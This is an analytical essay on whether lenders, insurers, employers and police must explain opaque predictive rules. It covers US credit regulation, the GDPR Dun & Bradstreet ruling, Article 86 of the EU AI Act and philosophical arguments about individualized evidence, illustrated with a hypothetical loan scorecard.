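The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. It also requires them to give reasons when they turn someone down, in an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires those reasons to be specific. According to a passage of the regulation quoted in a BankersOnline post, a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling Mara only that her score was 60 would therefore not be enough.

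The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, also publishes an official commentary on it. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose its principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The number of reasons isn't fixed, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a points-based score. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each feature with an average and picks the features where she falls furthest short. The average can come from applicants who scored at or slightly above the threshold, or from all applicants. With invented averages, the comparison for Mara looks like this:

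| Feature | Mara's points | Average at or just above the threshold | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of filing | 0 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 31 | 27.5 |
| Loan as a share of income | 20 | 17 | 23 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 13 | 12 |

The first method gives the day of filing (8 points short) and missed payments (6) as her reasons. The second gives the day of filing (8.5), the size of the loan (3) and missed payments (2.5). Two lenders with the same table could therefore send her different letters, although both would have to list the day of filing.

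But the letter can be very brief. The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". In the CFPB's example, a notice may give the reason as "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Mara's letter could list only "day of application" and "missed payments", and she wouldn't learn that applying on a Monday counted against her.

Carla, the tenant of three years on Taylor's scorecard, would be worse off. If her letter gave "length of residence" as the reason, she would assume that she hadn't lived there long enough. She couldn't tell from the letter that moving house would raise her score, because the wording the CFPB allows leaves out that nonsensical part of the rule.

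Under the commentary, a lender must disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". So a lender has to name a nonintuitive feature but doesn't have to explain how that feature relates to creditworthiness.

Requiring lenders only to name the feature has some merit. If they also had to explain why the age of a car matters, many would probably write down the first story that came to mind, and applicants couldn't check it. The name of the feature is at least true. It can also alert a lawyer or regulator, because a feature that nobody can account for may be a proxy for something the lender isn't allowed to use, such as race. But it is much less useful to an applicant who wants to know whether the rule is sound.

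The same duty applies when a loan officer decides without a score. The reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. This is hard to guarantee because people may not recognize what influenced them. In the stockings experiment, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, which seems to have affected their choices.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used in a refusal, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries about the applicant. The CFPB warns that this list doesn't replace the reasons for the refusal. The lender may have considered more than a bureau's score, and the applicant is entitled to know about those other considerations too.

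### Two circulars on complex models

A lender can easily find the principal reasons for a decision it made with a short table. If it used a network of fifty million weights, it has to rank the features by some method, and the ranking may misdescribe the network.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender whose model is too complex to understand must still give applicants the same specific reasons as any other lender. In Circular 2023-03, it warned that the common reasons lenders tick on sample refusal forms might not be specific enough. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

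The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents, issued since 2011, that the agency withdrew that day. According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that guidance is unlawful if it goes beyond the statute or regulation, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden of compliance.

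The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, so their withdrawal did not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons. That duty comes from the regulation and its commentary, which contain no exception for complex models. The Federal Reserve has a parallel set of sample forms. Under the instructions for those forms, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lenders still should not tick the closest reason on the list if it isn't the one they used. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". CustomsMobile's copy was last checked for updates on August 24, 2026.

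The CFPB's instructions for its forms, also in a copy checked in August 2026, still contain the exception that allows lenders to leave out how or why a factor counted. Even while the circulars were in force, they wouldn't have helped Mara much. The one on sample forms might have entitled her to a more specific reason, "applied on a Monday" instead of "day of application", but neither circular required lenders to explain why Mondays matter.

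### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company uses only automated means to make a decision that significantly affects them. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does.

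A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost ten euros a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good.

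An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the agency had broken the law. CK then tried to have the decision enforced, but the City Council of Vienna refused, although the agency had told her nothing more. A Viennese court took up her case and asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was a list of four things:

1. the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
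2. the mathematical formula behind the score;
3. the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
4. the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

For Mara's lender, this would be the whole table with her own rows marked. The expert also wanted CK to see scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate. The Viennese court pointed out that a company could otherwise send people false information and they would never know.

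The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The judges began with the word "meaningful", which has slightly different senses in the EU's languages. The Dutch word means "useful" and the Romanian word means "relevant", while the English and German words can mean that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges decided that these senses complement one another. From the Czech and Polish words for "logic", they took the idea that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied".

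A company can't meet its duty to explain an automated credit decision just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Nor can it avoid that duty by saying that its system is complicated. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The judges suggested that for a credit profile it could be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

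By this standard, the logistic formula a statistician might have sent Mara would fail without an explanation, even though it contains the entire rule. The table would probably pass, and so might the sentence "If you had applied on a Tuesday, we would have given you the loan." A lender with an inscrutable network could produce a similar sentence by rerunning the network with one fact changed, as in Tomas's case, but it might still struggle to describe the principles the network applied.

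The agency in Vienna had to do more because its explanation didn't match the result. The judges held that if the operator had used a different assessment from the one CK received, the agency would have to explain the difference.

### Whether "logic" includes the reason for a pattern

One could read the judgment as requiring more. The judges say the information is mainly meant to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. If Mara knows that her filing date counted, she can contest a mistake about it. But to show that the Monday pattern doesn't apply to her, she needs to know what produces it. The judges also cite official guidelines that tell companies to find simple ways to explain "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision. A rationale could include a reason for believing that borrowers who file on Mondays are risky.

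The narrower reading seems more likely. The guidelines offer the rationale and the criteria as alternatives, so a company that discloses its criteria has apparently done enough. The judges also say that a company must explain the procedure and principles by which it uses someone's data to get a result. A lender can do that fully even if it knows only that Monday loans default more often, but not why. The judges' example of a sufficient explanation describes how changing the inputs would change the outcome, which explains a particular decision without a theory about borrowers.

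The Viennese court had also asked whether companies must disclose where a model's features and settings came from. Those details would have partly explained why the model uses the rule it does. The judges answered with their general formula, which does not include this information.

The judges were firmer on trade secrets. Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business secret, but they ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance for all cases. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The German consumer federation could therefore write that a blanket appeal to trade secrecy no longer works. The ruling helps people when a company keeps its explanation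 secret, and the insistence on plain language helps when they lack the expertise to understand it, but neither helps when the company has no explanation of the pattern to disclose.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR's right covers only fully automated decisions, so a lender might avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* fills part of this gap. It covers decisions that people base on the output of a high-risk AI system, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An affected person who believes that such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and education among the high-risk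 uses.

Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026, although the EU has postponed much of the rest of the law. An Austrian government manual, Sozialministerium (2025), gave consumers that date before the postponement. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027, but it postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so the law's general start date still applies to it. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives that date as August 2, 2026.

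On this reading, the right has existed for two months, but it isn't clear that anyone can use it yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The amended law also exempts the operators of many high-risk systems already in use by that date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The text supports two opposing arguments. A lender could argue that it owes no explanation before December 2027, and perhaps none later if it doesn't significantly change its system's design. An applicant could answer that the legislators listed exactly which provisions they were postponing and did not include Article 86.

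Even when Article 86 clearly applies, it probably doesn't entitle Mara to learn why the day of filing matters. The article requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and "The day of filing lowered your score by ten points, and we refuse everyone below 65" describes both. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That could support a wider reading, for the same reason as under the GDPR, but the article's wording covers the decision and not why the statistical relationship exists.

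The postponed rules come closer to requiring an explanation of why a system uses a particular decision rule, because developers of high-risk systems will have to document their data and design choices. Developers must provide these documents mainly to regulators, so a rejected applicant won't usually see them.

### Credit scores in car insurance

In the 1990s, American insurers began to use people's credit records to set car insurance prices, which gave lawmakers a much harder case than the use of a car's age. A credit-based insurance score draws on the same records as an ordinary credit score, such as late payments and the amount someone owes, but it predicts insurance claims instead of default. Drivers who had never had an accident found that they were paying more because of an unpaid bill.

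In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Kiviat studied how state policymakers reacted when insurers defended credit-based insurance scores as predictive. The statistics were good, and many policymakers came to accept that people with worse scores did cost insurers more, but they kept asking why a credit record should have anything to do with driving. In most arguments about prediction, the statistics would have settled the matter, because insurers usually treat it as fair to charge people according to their expected cost.

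In 2007, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, published the best-known official study of credit-based insurance scores. The agency reported that the scores were effective predictors of risk in car insurance. Black and Hispanic drivers had low scores more often, but the scores also predicted risk within racial and ethnic groups, so they weren't simply a proxy for race. The agency mentioned several explanations for the link between credit and claims, but concluded that the evidence wasn't good enough to tell which of them, if any, was correct.

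In the same year, Patrick Brockett and Linda Golden gave a scientific version of the industry's story about personal responsibility, arguing that traits such as impulsiveness and a taste for risk could affect both how people handle money and how they drive. Another possible explanation is that a driver with savings may pay for a small repair herself, while a driver without savings has to make a claim. Insurers would then see more claims from people with bad credit even if everybody drove equally well.

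According to Kiviat, policymakers wanted to know the cause so they could judge who deserved to pay more. They were fairly comfortable with charging irresponsible people more, but much less comfortable with doing so to someone whose credit had collapsed after a divorce, an illness or the loss of a job. The score can't separate the two groups because it includes unpaid bills but not the reasons for them.

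Many states therefore wrote the distinction into law. A model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, came to include exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as serious illness, the death of a close relative, divorce, identity theft and involuntary unemployment. A customer whose credit has suffered because of one of these events can ask the insurer for a reasonable exception. The model law also requires insurers to give up to four reasons when a credit record leads to a worse price, and a phrase such as "poor credit history" is too general to count.

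Whether such exceptions make prices more accurate depends on which explanation is true. Suppose that 1,000 drivers with low scores make 100 claims a year, while 1,000 other drivers make 60, and that 200 of the low scores result from illness or divorce. If carelessness causes the extra claims, these 200 drivers are no more careless than anyone else and should make about 12 claims, so charging them less would correct a mistake in the score. But if people make more claims because they can't afford repairs, the 200 are as short of money as the others with low scores and should make about 20 claims, so the exception gives them a discount that other customers pay for.

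Lawmakers could reasonably want the exception in both cases, because they may think it wrong to charge people more for being ill. But they could say it makes prices more accurate only if they knew the first explanation was right. An insurer could have tested this by recording why its customers' scores had fallen and then counting their claims.

The policymakers asked why this pattern exists, a question that neither Regulation B nor the GDPR requires a lender to answer. Most states still let insurers use the scores without a settled answer, though California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't allow them in car insurance. Elsewhere, the demand for a causal explanation affected who could get an exception more than whether insurers could use the scores at all.

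### A rational explanation for each predictor

In 2020, an actuarial task force of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members regulate insurance in the American states, completed a white paper called *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. It lists information that regulators can request when an insurer files a pricing model. Much of this information concerns why the insurer uses a particular pricing rule, such as where the data came from and how the insurer selected its predictors.

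The list also includes a rational explanation, beyond a correlation, of why an increase in each predictor should raise or lower the model's predicted losses. The commissioners don't expect insurers to prove causation because they consider that impractical. They suggest that the regulator may need to look more closely at a predictor if the insurer can't offer a rational explanation for it.

This is guidance, so each state decides how far to follow it, and a missing explanation doesn't automatically disqualify a predictor. But if an insurer charged more for policies bought on a Monday, the regulator could still ask why, as Mara did, even if the insurer showed that the difference was large and had appeared again in new data.

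The weakness of this request is that an untested causal story may be enough to answer it. The analytics officer with the Firefox theory could easily have supplied one. The request probably works best against predictors that nobody can plausibly explain, and there are few of those.

### Where the Monday row would pass

Suppose Mara's lender reports everything it knows about the Monday row honestly and makes up no story. Under the most likely reading of each rule, it would fare like this:

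| Rule | What the company has to explain | Would the Monday row pass? |
|---|---|---|
| American credit law | The principal factors in a refusal | Yes, as "day of application" |
| GDPR | Which data it used and how, in terms the person can understand | Yes, if it tells her that applying on a Tuesday would have changed the result |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, once the right clearly applies |
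| Insurance review under the commissioners' paper | Why each predictor should raise or lower losses | Not on the explanation alone, though the regulator could still accept it after a closer look |

A "yes" means only that the lender would have met its duty to explain. Other laws could still forbid the rule, for instance if most Monday applicants belonged to one ethnic group.

The result supports Selbst and Barocas's view of the credit and privacy laws, although the American commentary shows that its drafters had noticed the problem Selbst and Barocas describe. It also suggests why insurance is different. Under the first three rules, a person receives an explanation after a decision about her, because she needs to know what happened in her case. The reason Monday loans go bad, if there is one, is the same for every applicant, so it makes more sense for a regulator to ask for that reason once,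 before thousands of people receive the same letter.

A regulator could also ask for evidence that an applicant couldn't easily check. If the lender blamed the comparison website, the regulator could request the default rates of Monday borrowers who came through the site and of those who did not. If the two groups defaulted equally often, the lender would have to withdraw its explanation, even if it sounded sensible.

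## Whether a decision may rest on a relationship nobody can explain

Mara's lender could comply with the rules on explaining credit decisions and still wonder whether it should turn people down because of a pattern it doesn't understand. Some writers would presume that it shouldn't. Others would allow it if the pattern has proved reliable, or if the lender built its model carefully. Still others start from what the lender owes the person it turns down.

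### Putting the burden on the employer

Under American employment law, a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage has a "disparate impact", and the employer has to show that the rule is related to the job. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, points out that this defence means little for a model that a program built by searching for correlations. The program chose its features because they went together with good performance, so any such model would pass. She argues roughly as follows:

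1. If two things are correlated but not causally related, the correlation may stop holding.
2. The employer may not notice, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have worked.
3. Meanwhile, the model may go on disadvantaging a protected group.
4. The employer chose the model and has the data, so it should have to show that the model is statistically valid and "substantively meaningful".

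One study found that people who "like" curly fries on Facebook tend to be more intelligent. An employer could screen applicants by these likes for years after the correlation had disappeared, because a rejected applicant has no way to show the employer that she would have been good at the job. By contrast, when a bank wrongly blocks a card payment, the customer complains and the bank can correct its model.

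An employer could deal with much of this without explaining anything. It could hire a few low-scoring applicants at random every year, as the lender with Taylor's card could have accepted some newcomers at random. It would need to do the same for causal relationships, because they can also stop mattering when the job changes.

Selbst and Barocas object to the last step. Courts have asked for a "manifest relationship" between a test and the job, and a model as a whole can have one even if none of its features does. The model only has to be good at predicting a sensible measure of job performance.

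The demand for statistical validity is easier to defend, because it can catch errors that a plausible explanation would hide. Kim gives an example about military service, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Of 900 white managers, 300 are veterans, and 54% of the veterans do well, compared with 60% of the rest. Of 100 Black managers, 30 are veterans, and 70% of them do well, compared with 50% of the rest. Overall, 55% of veterans do well, compared with 59% of other managers, so a model without data on race will count military service against every applicant, including Black applicants, for whom it should count in favor. Kim therefore wants employers to keep information about race in their data, so that someone can check for such errors.

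### A favourite song

*Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2016) presents a stricter rule as the opinion of a fictional court in a city of talking animals, borrowed from the film *Zootopia*. The city's police department trains a model on its personnel files after deleting each officer's species. The model predicts an index of job performance, and the department hires applicants who score at least 120. One of the model's thousands of features is the applicant's favourite song by a certain pop singer. Naming the right song adds 1.8 points for an applicant who otherwise resembles one particular officer. Almost all the officers hired since the department adopted the model are meat-eaters.

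Four officers illustrate the problem:

| Officer | Eats | Model's score | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | plants | 100 | 50 |
| Bert | meat | 150 | 100 |
| Charles | plants | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | meat | 150 | 200 |

The scores are right on average, since the two officers who score 100 have an average performance of 100, and the two who score 150 average 150. The correlation between score and performance is about 0.45. But all meat-eaters get one score and all plant-eaters get another, so the score depends only on diet. The department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is better at the job.

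The fictional court reasons in four steps:

- An employer may not select people by species, even if species predicts performance.
- Selecting them by features that only reveal their species, such as a home address in the lions' district, amounts to the same thing.
- A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it is doing this or measuring something relevant to the job.
- The department controls the model and the data, so it should bear the cost of nobody knowing.

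The department can defend its model by finding the hidden variable that connects the song with police work. For example, it might have evidence that fast music motivates officers to exercise and that fitter officers catch more criminals. It could then measure motivation directly instead of asking about music.

Selbst and Barocas reply that some legitimate trait that nobody has identified may affect both musical taste and job performance. If so, the department would lose a sound model because it couldn't explain why the model worked. Grimmelmann and Westreich admit that the model might be measuring something legitimate, but they want the employer, rather than the rejected applicants, to bear the risk that it isn't.

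The third step leaves out a way to investigate without finding the cause. The department could check whether plant-eaters who name the song perform better than other plant-eaters. If they do, that would answer the worst suspicion, that the song is only a proxy for species, though it could still partly reveal species. The Federal Trade Commission used a similar check when it found that insurance scores predicted risk within racial groups. The fictional court isn't consistent about whether this would be enough. It says a causal explanation isn't absolutely required, then refuses to accept an incomprehensible model as a business necessity.

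American guidelines on hiring tests allow an employer to rely on a statistically significant correlation with job performance. In a study of hiring technology, Upturn (2018) called for vigorous debate about how much a correlation should count as a sign of validity.

Grimmelmann and Westreich limit their rule to models that disadvantage a protected group. If Monday applicants were a cross-section of the population, the rule wouldn't require Mara's lender to explain anything.

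### A search warrant without a reason

In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) imagines police asking a judge for a warrant to search a flat because a "Contraband Detector" has displayed the flat's address. The tool uses more than a hundred variables and is correct about 80% of the time, but the officers don't know why it picked this flat. The US Constitution requires "probable cause" for a warrant, and an 80% chance of finding contraband seems high enough to meet that standard.

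He thinks the judge should refuse, because the requirement exists to make police account for their decisions as well as to reduce errors. A judge has to compare the officers' explanation with the best innocent one and check that theirs is consistent with constitutional values, which she cannot do if they give her only an address.

This could harm innocent people. If officers who explain their suspicions were right half the time (an invented figure), they would have to search 160 homes to find 80 weapons, and 80 of those households would be innocent. The detector would find the same number by searching 100 homes, 20 of them innocent. Anyone who prefers the officers has to say what the 60 additional innocent households gain from the explanation. The best answer is probably that an explanation lets a judge stop police from relying on forbidden grounds, such as the residents' religion, which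 a success rate would not reveal.

Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, replies that no real tool is so uninformative. Police could change the inputs and see how the prediction changes, or ask the engineers what data they used. He agrees that "the data says so" is an unsatisfactory explanation, but he thinks Brennan-Marquez never specifies what kind of explanation would be enough. From tests like these, the judge could learn which facts made the tool pick the flat. If the decisive fact were the day the residents put out their rubbish, she would understand the rule but not why that day predicted weapons.

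Brennan-Marquez doesn't think a plausible mechanism is always enough, either. In another example, 80% of homes that use ten times the average amount of electricity have turned out to contain drug factories. It is easy to see why a drug factory would need that much power, but many innocent activities would too. Selbst answers that a well-trained model would account for the innocent alternatives. That is true only of alternatives that leave some trace in its data.

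### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Nobody fully understands how lithium steadies moods. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses these drugs to argue that medicine can reasonably rely on things it can't explain. He adds that theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so people who insist on an explanation may choose a treatment that sounds plausible over one that works. He concludes that a system should be judged mainly by whether careful testing has shown it to be accurate for a particular use.

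The history of heart medicine supports his point about theories. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large trial then found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

But the comparison with medicines assumes that companies have similar evidence. Researchers test a drug by giving it to randomly chosen patients, whereas Mara's lender has only looked through its records. The lender only wants to predict who will default, though, and doesn't claim that filing on a Monday affects people, so the Monday row is more like a diagnostic test than a drug. The lender could still run a trial by scoring half of its applicants with the row and half without it, then comparing the defaults and refusals in the two groups.

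A trial would show how well the Monday row works now, but the result would probably go out of date sooner than a drug trial's, because the loan market changes much faster than human chemistry. The row would also stop working if applicants knew about it and waited a day to apply, whereas aspirin works just as well on patients who have read about it.

The two cases also differ morally. A patient takes aspirin for her own headache and can refuse it, whereas Mara is disadvantaged by a rule that mainly benefits the lender and perhaps its other borrowers, and nobody asks for her consent. Even perfect evidence that the row reduces defaults wouldn't show that the rule is fair to her.

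The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain accepts that people sometimes have good reason to use an answer before they understand it, but in 2019 he warned that doing so builds up "intellectual debt". One unexplained drug may be harmless, but patients take several, and pharmacists who don't know how the drugs work can't predict which ones will interact badly. With 10 drugs there are 45 pairs to test, and with 100 there are 4,950. Models can combine in a similar way. If a landlord's model uses the lender's score, and the lender drops the Monday row from that score, the change could affect who gets a flat even though the landlord's model hasn't changed.

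Explanations would not remove this problem entirely, because engineers who understand every part of a machine still have to test the whole. The argument therefore supports limiting and recording how models feed into one another more strongly than it supports banning every unexplained feature.

The expert testing that Afroogh and colleagues proposed in 2026 is close to London's position. The lender could easily compare its predictions with outcomes, but an expert would have no established knowledge about Mondays to use.

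### Keeping a record of the choices

Selbst and Barocas think neither accuracy nor intuition can settle whether a strange rule is acceptable. They propose looking at how developers made the model. They argue that justifying a model means comparing its developers' choices with society's priorities, and that developers should document those choices because most of them aren't visible in the finished model.

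A predatory lender can use an accurate prediction of default to find people with few other options and charge them more than the risk warrants. Anyone can condemn this practice without looking inside the model, and a perfect causal explanation of why people default would not make it any better.

In another of their examples, a credit model uses social media data that predicts default for no obvious reason, and Black applicants do worse under it. They sue, and their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with credit. She can only answer that the data shows a connection. Under the rules proposed by Kim or by Grimmelmann and Westreich, the lender would probably lose.

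If the lender had kept records, the engineer might be able to show that her team had tried the model with and without the social media data. Perhaps the model accepted 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants without the data, and 60% and 50% with it. A court that threw out the data because nobody could explain it would then widen the gap. She might also be able to show from the records that more intuitive features worked equally well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas find cost harder to judge as a justification, but they want courts to consider it.

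They suggest two ways for outsiders to see such records. Developers could publish an impact statement, as American agencies do before large building projects. It would list the options the developers rejected, their reasons, and the likely effects of each option, including doing nothing. Or developers could keep the records private until a regulator or a court asks for them.

For the Monday row, such a record would show why the row is in the table, but not why Monday borrowers default. Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will remain hard to judge even with documentation. The record can still show whether the lender had a good reason to use a relationship it couldn't explain. Here it would count against the lender, which apparently never asked whom the row would exclude or how much it would lose by dropping the row.

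A company could also document a bad rule thoroughly, or write its records with a future judge in mind. Outsiders can check some of the claims, for example by running the credit model without the social media data, but they can't easily find out which alternatives the developers never thought of.

In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón (2025) rely even more on institutions. They want organisations to remove any opacity that comes from secrecy or poor documentation, set limits on systems that are too complex to follow, and then earn people's trust through oversight and a right to challenge decisions. They point out that citizens trust public health authorities without understanding the biochemistry of vaccines.

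But citizens who trust a vaccine can assume that some scientists understand it. Nobody at the lender or anywhere else understands why the Monday row predicts default, even though the row is neither secret nor complex. If Mara appealed, a review board could check that she had filed on a Monday and that the row still predicted default, but it couldn't tell her whether the pattern applied to someone like her.

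### What the company owes the person it turns down

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe explanations to the people who depend on them for loans and jobs. She thinks these people need to be able to represent their own interests to those who decide, an ability she calls informed self-advocacy, and that they can't do this without knowing what the rules are and why the institution has them.

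To argue that the Monday row shouldn't apply to her, Mara would need to know its cause, such as the comparison website she never used. She would still need to know this even if a regulator or consumer group challenged the whole row for all applicants, because they would have little reason to mention that she had applied directly.

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023) that people who make important decisions about others owe them duties of consideration. Roughly, decision-makers must make a proper effort to learn the facts that matter in someone's case and respond to those facts appropriately. Relying on an opaque system can prevent them from doing so.

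The lender could reply that the filing day matters because it predicts default, and that ignoring it would mean considering less about Mara. But learning another fact about her can make the filing day uninformative. If the website explains the pattern, Mara's risk is the same as that of anyone else who applied directly, regardless of filing day. A lender that can't explain the pattern doesn't know to ask how she came to apply. This seems to be the best reason to think that a fair decision about an individual can depend on understanding a pattern in the data about many people.

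In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson set a stronger requirement, that evidence against someone must be causally connected with the particular fact at issue. One may have caused the other, or both may have the same cause. In her example, a cab has injured someone at night, and six out of ten cabs in town belong to the Red Cab company. Thomson thinks a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that figure alone, even though it makes a red cab more likely than not. A witness's report of seeing a red cab is different, because the colour of the cab would have caused the report.

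Courts seem to share some of this discomfort. *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Berman, 2020) reports that courts have consistently found that statistical likelihood isn't individualized enough to justify a search, at least when people produced the statistics.

One objection is that judging a witness also requires statistics. The witness in Tversky and Kahneman's cab problem identified colours correctly in 80% of tests, and a court that believed him would be relying on that percentage. A court would also make more mistakes if it believed a poor witness and ignored the fact that nearly all the cabs were one colour.

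Thomson's demand, applied strictly to lending, would also exclude familiar evidence. If a borrower missed a payment because of a bank's error, the missed payment on her record has nothing to do with how she will handle a loan. The demand makes more sense for blaming someone for an accident than for predicting repayment, where nobody has done anything wrong yet. Another difficulty is that the Monday row might meet the demand without anyone knowing. Some undiscovered cause could connect Mara's filing day with her own risk, but the lender couldn't show her that it did.

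### Whether people can give better reasons

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to a standard people don't meet. In his later paper on explaining machine-learning decisions, Zerilli puts humans in the same category as deep networks, because even a description of every operation in a brain or a network would not tell anyone how it reached a conclusion. Officials usually explain their decisions by citing beliefs and desires. A judge might say she gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli thinks such an explanation is often enough to assess whether a decision was justified, provided that it also lets people follow the system's behaviour.

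This is a good reply to people who demand a full account of a network's workings, but it is less helpful for the Monday row. A loan officer could say that he believes Monday applicants are riskier and wants to avoid defaults. That explanation has the right form and accurately predicts whom he will refuse. Mara would then ask why he believes it. His records give him a better answer than a hunch would, but she'd still want to know what Mondays have to do with her.

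We can hold people and machines to the same standard without accepting unexplained rules from either. The unnoticed influence of defendants' faces on bail decisions is a reason to check judges more carefully, not to check programs less. It can even be reasonable to ask more of programs. A lender can run the same applicant through its table a thousand times with one fact changed, but it can't test a loan officer this way because the officer would remember the applicant. A row in the table also affects far more people than one officer's odd belief does.

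### The applicant who installed her own browser

All of these views apply to an employer that prefers people who installed their own web browser. At a hypothetical call centre, 60% of past employees who had done so stayed for at least a year, compared with 50% of the others. The call centre has 400 jobs and 1,000 applicants, 400 of whom installed their own browser. If it hires those 400, it can expect 240 of them to stay, compared with 216 if it picked 400 applicants at random. The rule therefore prevents 24 early departures and excludes 600 people, half of whom would have stayed.

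Grimmelmann and Westreich would not require an explanation if applicants from every ethnic group were equally likely to have installed a browser. They would require one if far fewer applicants from one group had done so because many of them share a computer on which they can't install anything. If 280 of the 500 applicants from one group had installed a browser, but only 120 of the 500 from the group with shared computers, a company that hired the applicants who had installed one would hire 56% of the first group and 24% of the second. It would then have to show what installing a browser indicates about an applicant. A theory that people who install browsers are informed consumers wouldn't be enough without evidence. Kim wouldn't let the employer rely on a guess about some unobserved trait, either.

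London's approach would allow the rule in both versions, as long as it kept working. To test whether it worked, the company would have to hire some people who hadn't installed a browser. It would also have to keep checking, because *The Atlantic* reported the original finding in 2015, and applicants who read about it could install a browser just to satisfy the rule.

For Selbst and Barocas, the same rule could be acceptable at a company with records showing that its old rule, which favoured long careers, had excluded even more people from the second group and that a work test predicted no better, but not at a company that used the browser only because its website happened to log it.

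An applicant who had stayed in her last job for nine years would have a complaint against either company. On Grant, Behrends and Basl's view, a company that rejected her over her browser without looking at those nine years wouldn't have considered her properly, however accurate its predictions were overall. Thomson's demand could also rule out evidence in favour of an applicant. For example, if a man's nephew had set up his computer, the browser would be evidence about the nephew rather than the man.

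Finding the cause could make the rule harder to defend. Suppose the company learned that people who share a computer at home are also more likely to share the care of small children, and that they leave when their shifts change at short notice. The predictions would be as accurate as before, but the company would know that it was turning people away because of their family duties. It could also try giving employees fixed shifts, which might keep more of them than the browser rule did.
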